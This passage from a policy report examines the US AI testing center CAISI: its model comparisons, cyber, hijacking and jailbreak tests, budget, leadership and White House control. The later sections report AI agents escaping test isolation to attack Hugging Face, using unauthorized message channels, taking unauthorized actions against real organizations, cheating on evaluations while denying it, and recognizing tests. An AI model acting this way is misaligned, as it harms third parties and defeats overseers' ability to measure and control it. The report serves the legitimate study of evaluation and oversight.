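The Center doesn't appear to have replied publicly, but the V4 Pro report contains part of an answer. The Center committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well after seeing the results. It also gave equal weight to each of five fields and published its formula. These steps make deliberate bias harder, but someone still had to choose the benchmarks. A set with more math and less hacking would have produced a smaller gap.

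The choice of scale could also explain some of the disagreement. V4 Pro scored 90.4% on GPQA-Diamond and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. The gap is only 5 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer are more than twice as high, which equals about 140 points on the Center's scale. As scores approach 100%, a gap in percentage points tends to shrink even if the gap in odds is growing. Neither scale is wrong, but a reader who sees only one chart could easily be misled.

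The better evidence of politics is in how officials presented the results. Lutnick announced the 2025 DeepSeek report by claiming that "American AI dominates", and the Center also counted how often the models echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives. But the Center has also published findings that don't fit that message, including on cost.

### What the models cost to run

In 2025 the Center found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to perform at a similar level across 13 benchmarks. The American model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Seven months later, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

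To find a fair comparison for V4 Pro, the Center excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The Center then compared the two models' average cost on the tasks both had solved.

List prices alone wouldn't have shown which model was cheaper to use. V4 Pro costs more than GPT-5.4 mini for new input ($1.74 per million tokens, compared with $0.75), but less for stored input that is reread ($0.0145, compared with $0.075) and for output ($3.48, compared with $4.50). If both models used the same number of tokens, which they rarely do, reading a 100,000-token document and writing a 5,000-token summary would cost about $0.19 with V4 Pro and $0.10 with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent task with 100,000 tokens of new input, 5 million tokens of stored input and 50,000 tokens of output would cost about $0.42 with V4 Pro and $0.68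 with GPT-5.4 mini.

The method leaves out the cost of tasks that a model fails. A buyer pays for those too, so a model that is cheap when it succeeds could be expensive overall if it often runs for an hour and then fails.

### Tests of cyber skill

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Software checks for 16 signs of progress, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. The score is the percentage of these signs the model achieves across all the flaws, so GLM-5.2's score of 21% doesn't mean it could fully exploit a fifth of them.

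UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% but never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The two institutes also tested K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%.

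That one success still matters because Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also said a real attack would be harder, because the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalize the agent for setting off alarms, and was designed to have a way in.

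The institutes published these findings on 23 July, one week after K3's release and up to four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. A developer can still decide to withhold the weights at that point, although neither institute could have forced Moonshot to do so. Publishing this early made the evaluation less complete. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability depended on ExploitBench alone.

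The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but the Center's own report from the same month gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, and neither report explains it.

### Tests of hijacking and safeguards

In its 2025 report, the Center found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. NIST's summary gives the ratio without the underlying rates. They could be 1% and 12% or 5% and 60%, and that difference would matter to a company deciding whether to use the model.

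The Center now has a private benchmark for this, HijackEval. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain an attack. The Center tries 31 publicly known attacks on each model in a set of practice scenarios, picks the one that works best, and measures its success in new scenarios so that the choice of attack doesn't inflate the result.

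None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The Center then used an automated system that repeatedly generates new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed models. This automated test covered only one malicious task and one delivery method, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

The reports also cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model of 2025 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the Center used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks but include no stated malicious intent. Testing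 only the 30 requests would have made GLM-5.2 look much safer than it is.

For these tests, the Center used the public versions of the American models, with their filters on. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, because people who run it on their own computers wouldn't have any. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models and gave more detail. The Center scored only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the biology was correct, so the results don't measure how useful GLM-5.2 would be to someone making a weapon.

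The Center describes its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse those models. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter the model to remove its refusals, and the Center did not test altered versions.

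## Who controls the Center's money, staff and publications

Congress sets NIST's budget, and the Commerce Secretary oversees the Center. Since spring 2026, White House officials have reportedly become more involved in running it. Congress has still not formally authorized the Center, as FedScoop noted. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 changes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

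### The budget

The Center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. But Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the explanatory statement for the fiscal year 2026 spending law, in which Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science. "Up to" $10 million was for work through the Center, so NIST could follow this wording and still give the Center less.

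Ten million dollars is about half a percent of NIST's $1.85 billion. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads (an invented but plausible figure), $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for the computing time that long tests of AI agents need. In an April letter to appropriators, House members asked for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

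Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the Center's 2026 funding higher, at about $15 million. That figure includes half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that the Center is spreading over two years. The loan probably explains why Transformer says the British institute has "almost six times" the Center's funding, while the Associated Press figure implies eight times. A British budget of about $85 million would be roughly consistent with both ratios. Transformer also says the British institute has more than three times the Center's staff.

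The Center's budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, was still unsettled that autumn. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the spending bill that covers the Commerce Department, had been ready for the full House since May. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) didn't release its bills until 12 November, and the two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

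### Bills that would put the Center into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363). The committee's text would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The new name would be the existing Center's fourth.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. It could authorize $20 million and again appropriate $10 million.

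Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the Center needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, thought the right figure might be higher still (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). There may also have been a procedural reason for the lower figure. Two unnamed people told Transformer that House rules kept the bill under a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriators.

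The committee also expanded the Center's duties in the bill by adopting an amendment directing it to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development. The amendment came from George Whitesides, who had asked Kratsios about recursive self-improvement in January. But Obernolte withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the Center may hire, so if the bill passed in this form, the Center would take on the added work with the cap still in place.

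A draft of the Great American AI Act goes further. It would authorize $100 million a year for three years, move the Center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the organizations that audit frontier developers. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Transformer reports that most Democrats do not support it for this reason. A Senate bill, S. 3952, also has a section on the Center. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December.

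A law would make the Center harder to abolish or rename by announcement, and that stability might help it recruit. A law alone would not make the Center independent, because its staff would still work for a Commerce Secretary whom the president can dismiss. Unless the law required the Center to publish, the secretary could still tell staff not to.

### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the Center's director and held the job for four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House asked Burns to resign after realizing where he had worked. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. It does not appear to have explained the removal publicly, so the reason given here comes from press reports.

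Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure and named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head of the Center. An unnamed department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, his exit is less alarming than it looked, but the Center had no long-term director after Burns left. It still had none on 8 November, when the Associated Press published its account.

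Raman runs an agency with about 185 times the Center's budget, so he can give the Center only part of his attention. Finding a permanent director may also be hard. A handful of companies employ many of the people who know frontier models well, and if the White House objects to candidates from one of those companies, there will be fewer people to choose from.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

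Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, puts three bodies in charge of a new process for testing frontier models: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Secretary "through" NIST's director. The order does not mention the Center.

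The process has five steps:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is above the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Pentagon.
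4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a few banks and power companies on 1 May. It could give the government access from 1 April and release the model to the public in June, or never. Thirty days is the maximum, so a shorter period of access would also meet the order's terms. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license, permit or preclearance for new models.

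NIST's director has a say in designing the process, but the order does not name NIST among those the NSA's director must consult about a particular model. The process also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The Center's agreements with developers extend to biological and chemical risks, so the order doesn't replace all of the Center's work.

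Classified benchmarks protect against contamination, and security agencies can build them from knowledge they could never put in a public test, such as an unpatched software flaw. But a developer can't check its own model against the threshold and has to ask the agencies, which share their assessments only "as appropriate".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that attackers could target the sensitive model details that the government collects. The order came with no new money and does not make clear which organizations should do the technical work of building the benchmarks.

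The administration also acted outside the voluntary process. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, and that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talking to officials. A developer that saw this may feel it has little choice about a "voluntary" review, and may hesitate to show the government a model that officials could then restrict.

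### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

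The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, in a letter the nonprofit shared with The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The order required a classified benchmarking process but didn't require the framework to be secret. The framework is supposed to cover how developers take part, how long the government keeps access, and how it protects their trade secrets. Officials could presumably publish most of that without revealing any test questions.

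The Center's part in the framework is also unclear. Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, reports that the Center "plays a role" in it, and Transformer wrote in July that the role would reportedly be "crucial", but neither describes the role. The Center might run some of the tests, lend staff to the NSA or only comment on methods, and these would give it very different amounts of influence.

On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. They argued that sudden restrictions from a "black-box" process could push customers toward Chinese models, and they wanted Congress to put a public framework into law. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

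### Which publications stopped

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the Center to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. The article, which Hindustan Times republished, attributes this to "people familiar with the matter". White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that Cairncross was doing excellent work and the whole administration was working closely together. In her quoted remarks, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

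The same unnamed people said the Center kept testing models internally, and they described a struggle over who should do the testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, while other officials complained that the order gave a new group work the Center was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the Center's power. Its support is evidence that a leading developer found the testing useful, though OpenAI may also prefer a civilian tester that can't block a release over a security agency that might delay one.

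The Center still published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the halt was not complete at first. The instruction may have allowed exceptions for foreign models, or it may have been looser than the Journal's sources thought. The Center doesn't appear to have published an assessment since then. If officials meant the halt to last only until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August.

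The Center stopped publishing findings about particular models but continued to publish work on how to test, including the autumn incident document and draft guide to measuring uplift. The Associated Press's statement in November that the Center had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

This pattern makes sense if security was the reason for the halt, since a guide to designing an uplift study reveals nothing about any company's model. But without the findings, outsiders can't check whether the Center follows its own advice. In its draft benchmark guide, for example, NIST asks evaluators to report their uncertainty, but nobody outside the government can see whether an unpublished assessment includes a margin of error.

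The Journal's unnamed sources also said that White House officials ordered the removal of the May announcement of new testing agreements. Transformer independently reported that the page had disappeared but did not explain why, so only the claim about who ordered the removal depends on those sources. A press-release service still carries NIST's text, but the removal took down the official source for the Center's claim to have completed more than 40 evaluations.

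In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. The article doesn't name the members or give an answer. The five senators' letter was about access to models and the framework, and it is unclear whether anyone asked about the missing reports in writing.

### Supervision from the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA attributes the plan to an unnamed White House official. An unnamed senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the Center with him. That would have been in April, the month the White House removed Burns.

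Two former government officials told the Associated Press for an 8 November article that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article doesn't name. This may be how the October plan is being carried out, or it may be a separate arrangement. There is no public confirmation that the three officials have moved.

An informal arrangement is harder to scrutinize than a formal transfer. After a transfer, Congress would know whom to question about a delayed report. Under an informal arrangement, the Commerce Department remains officially responsible, but the person who made the decision may work outside the department.

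In October, Trump added another body, the "Super Intelligence Force." CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he announced it after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, and the White House confirmed in a statement that he had formally established it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member. Clayton's job is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It is unclear whether the force can give the Center instructions, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the Center.

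By late 2026, the Commerce Secretary, NIST's director, Kratsios, Cairncross and perhaps Clayton all had some claim to direct the Center, which had a $10 million budget. National security officials had become more prominent among them. According to the Journal, a section on AI threats in an early June White House memorandum on AI and national security mentions security officials but not the Center.

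### The case for secrecy and closeness

Supporters of secrecy can point out that detailed assessments are useful to attackers. Each report might look harmless, but someone could combine several into a guide to choosing a model for a particular crime. When the Pentagon's weapons-testing office took its public reports offline in 2026, an official made a similar argument, that adversaries could use AI tools to compile profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to Federal News Network and Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

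Confidentiality can also improve testing, because a company may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off if it trusts that no embarrassing result will reach its competitors.

The argument for placing the Center closer to the White House is that it would have more influence. In Transformer's account of the restrictions on Anthropic's models, the Center's evaluations had little effect on what happened. The Center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its capabilities, but senior officials and business leaders with access to the president competed to shape the decision. If people who understood the test results had worked for Kratsios or Cairncross, they might have corrected a mistaken claim about what the model could do. The White House official who spoke to The Information also cited poor coordination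 with the Commerce Department as a reason to bring the Center's leaders closer.

Britain offers some evidence that a close relationship with the head of government doesn't have to ruin a testing body. Jade Leung is both the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute has a good reputation for its technical work.

Some people also told the Associated Press that closeness could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence seems more likely, because the White House science office that Kratsios directs has a budget of only $8.0 million a year, according to a July hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). Any extra money would have to come from Congress or another agency.

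### The case for independence and public results

The main argument for independence is that White House officials have an interest in the results. Trump wants American companies to win a race with China, and Lutnick used the Center's DeepSeek report to announce American dominance. An official who controls publication could hold back a finding that an American model is easy to hijack, or release only the comparisons that American models win. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result.

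The administration's dispute with Anthropic shows how political oversight could make the Center's findings less credible. If the Center found a serious flaw in an Anthropic model while reporting to officials in conflict with the company, Anthropic could say the finding was political. If the Center found the model safe, those officials might be tempted to ignore the finding. Even a completely honest evaluator would struggle to be believed in that position. This would also hurt the White House, which needs credible findings to justify restricting a model.

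Public results also let outsiders find mistakes. The Decoder could challenge the Center's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models because the Center had published its scores and methods. With a classified benchmark, even basic questions are hard to answer. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises the questions of who gets to evaluate the most powerful systems, on what terms, and who learns the conclusions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials should explain decisions with such public consequences "in the public eye". He also warned that treating model safety as a national security matter could overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

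Security is a convincing reason to withhold test questions, working attacks and unfixed flaws, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a test took place, the risks it covered, or whether the developer fixed what the evaluators found. Developers already publish some of this information. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from the Center. The Center may have found some that the companies kept confidential. Attackers can already read the British findings, so withholding comparable American ones protects less than it seems to.

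The format the senators requested for their reply, an unclassified document with a classified annex, could also work for assessments. The Center could publish the model's name, the risks tested, the number of attempts and a general conclusion, and put the details in the annex. It could delay publication until the developer had fixed any flaws. Someone who thinks even a general conclusion shows attackers which model to use would still object, though developers' own announcements often do that already.

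The Center's closeness to the White House is harder to judge, because the Center could advise the White House without being controlled by it. For example, it could brief Kratsios and Cairncross on every result and still publish on a fixed schedule that neither could change. The reported arrangement is more worrying because Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop the assessments, would also supervise some of the people who write them. Both reports cite unnamed officials, but they come from different news organizations and are consistent with what the Center has and hasn't published.

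A legal duty to publish would help but would not guarantee public access. The law requires the Pentagon's testing office to post its annual reports online, but the office put them behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross could cite that law when they demanded an explanation. Members of Congress who ask about the Center's missing assessments have no comparable law to cite.

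## What frontier-risk testing needs, and how NIST's work compares

Even an independent Center with a legal duty to publish would need tests that work on the most capable models. Evaluators learned a lot in 2026 about what such tests require, often because a test broke down. Most of the public evidence concerns hacking and software. Tests of whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons have similar needs, and also require uplift studies with human participants.

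### Access before release can be too late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of this activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents in OpenAI's training runs had already reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. An evaluator who received only models about to go on sale would have missed both incidents.

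The Center's agreements with developers allow joint research as well as tests before release, and that research could include models still in training. But NIST didn't mention models that a developer keeps for itself in its announcement, and the June executive order provides for early access before a planned release.

An evaluator also needs enough access to the model. For a June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, received the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to leave two OpenAI models out of part of a study because it lacked full access to their reasoning. It is unclear how much of this access the Center receives.

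### Tasks that stay harder than the models

The UK institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks for an AI agent to attack, quickly became easy. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, no publicly released model before April 2026 had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step range that the two governments later used to test Kimi K3. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had since completed both of the institute's ranges. By late July, four closed models had solved The Last Ones, and the best succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts.

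The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. The Jakarta Post quoted the institute's statement that the range "was solved the first time we used it."

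Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in. The institute told the models to obtain an administrator's credential for the research network and gave them no hints. The sources are Engadget, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

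| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | not applicable | not applicable |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the larger problem is that models can't score any higher on the range. The two Astra models differ only in time and cost, and a much better model would also score 100%. NIST's statistical methods can't solve this, because a perfect score shows only that a model's ability is above a certain level.

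The result doesn't establish that either model could break into a well-defended company from outside. The range had automated defenses but no security staff to notice the attack and respond. The network was small, with no cloud services, and the models' safeguards were off. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. The result is still good evidence of rapid progress, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably from the same starting position. The institute plans to fix the error and test models from both outside and inside the network, according to Mathur.

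Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a private company's harder test, which uses real software and hardware and has four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any of the "Elite" ones. A test with several difficulty levels can stay useful for longer.

In July, the Center's published cyber tests still left room for higher scores. The best score on ExploitBench was 57.2%, although that was before OpenAI released either Astra model. For a long simulated attack, the Center used the UK institute's cyber range, and it doesn't appear to have described one of its own.

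### Enough effort to find a model's limits

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. For its GLM-5.2 report, the Center capped each task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond at 1 million weighted tokens, counting repeated input at 2%. Even if all 73.1 million tokens had been repeated input, the run would have used about 1.46 million weighted tokens, so the Center's cap would have stopped the typical successful attack before it finished.

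The tasks are different, so this doesn't mean the Center's cap was wrong for comparing American and Chinese models. But caps can greatly affect results. The UK institute's researchers found in May that without a cap on tokens, models would succeed so often that the institute could no longer reliably estimate the length of the cyber tasks they can handle.

The Center can test at this scale, since the joint test of Kimi K3 allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price, which even a testing center with a $10 million budget can afford. The five months of expert work needed to build a range are much harder to find. NIST's draft benchmark guide lists both cost control and performance optimization as principles, but an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should give much more weight to performance optimization.

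### Models that cheat or recognize a test

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

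| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

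METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Because the measurement failed, METR, an outside evaluator, was more dependent on the developer's own results.

All the models in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When the institute asked afterward, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

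NIST's public work is strongest here. The Center published its findings on cheating in December 2025, more than seven months before the UK institute's study. It defined a solution as cheating if it makes the measurement invalid. This definition is useful because evaluators can apply it without guessing at a model's intentions. NIST reports that at least 4.8% of logs from the Center's internal version of CVE-Bench contained a success due to cheating. That figure isn't comparable to the UK rates, which count attempts.

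CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* also explains how the Center finds such cases. Several language models read each transcript along with a list of known tricks and the intended solution. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the Center counted a case as cheating if the average was at least 5. Another evaluator could copy this procedure fairly easily, but would have to check the models' scores against cases that people had read.

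NIST has published less work on models that recognize when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. In an April experiment, the UK's AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. According to AISI, the agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. A model that can do this might behave better for a government tester than for a customer. The Center doesn't appear to have published a similar experiment.

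### Test environments that hold

The Hugging Face break-in was a large containment failure. About 700 agents attacked the company over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorized, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). These figures come from an investigation by METR (2026), which sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

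Monitoring is of limited use if the person who receives an alert doesn't know when to stop a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the company closed some of the gaps the agents had used and resumed testing. It began stopping the runs on 19 July, 22 days after the alert.

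The difficulty of the tasks made the problem worse. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Evaluators need unsolved tasks to measure the next model, but agents that get stuck on them may look for a way around the rules. One partial remedy would be to let an agent report that it can't solve a task, and to score an honest report higher than a prohibited solution.

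The UK institute had its own incident a few days later. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused harm. It stopped the tests on 28 July, within about an hour of noticing the behavior, which had begun three days earlier.

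The UK institute had deliberately left internet access on in its test environment because human attackers have it too. No agent broke out, so stronger barriers against escape would not have prevented the incident on their own. The institute decided to require a specific reason for internet access, monitor tests as they run, and design them on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Alspach reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts drew a similar lesson from the OpenAI case and recommended fully isolated test environments. Isolation makes tests somewhat less realistic, since an offline agent can't look up a technique or download a tool as an attacker would.

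The Center's autumn document on incidents during training and evaluation deals directly with this subject, but it came out after both incidents. In May, NIST (2026) held an event that included a talk on responding to attacks on AI models and agents, but protecting a model from attackers is different from keeping it inside a test. The UK institute had released a toolkit for isolating agents in August 2025 and a benchmark that tests whether they can break out in March 2026. NIST doesn't appear to have released anything comparable, although the Center runs its evaluations on the UK institute's Inspect software.

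### Results in time to matter

NIST released its draft benchmark guide in January 2026 and apparently still had no final version ten months later. Help Net Security reported METR's finding that AI's software engineering capability had been doubling roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. If that pace continued, the length of tasks models can complete would have grown about fivefold over those ten months.

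Some of the guide's advice, such as writing down what a test measures, will stay useful however capable models become. Advice on token budgets, cheating and isolation goes out of date much faster, and a comment period of 60 or 90 days is too slow for it.

The Center can work quickly when it doesn't need a comment period. It published its findings on cheating as a blog post, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model. But reviewing transcripts for cheating takes time, and the UK institute warns that if developers release models faster, evaluators may struggle to do the checking that a high-confidence result requires. Building a set of tests and review tools before a model arrives would help more than asking staff to work faster.

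### Findings that can change a release

The clearest case of a dangerous-capability finding that changed a release in 2026 came from a developer, OpenAI. It concluded from benchmarks and expert assessments that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. In response to the finding, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company strengthened protections against harmful cyber use, isolated the model more strictly, monitored its full activity, and required an alignment evaluation (a check for unwanted behavior) before staff could use such models internally.

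The threshold mattered because OpenAI had decided in advance what reaching it would mean. The UK institute's Zero Energy result supports the rating, but it came about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged whether the model met it, and chose the response.

Outside evaluators have less influence. METR disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. METR said it changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

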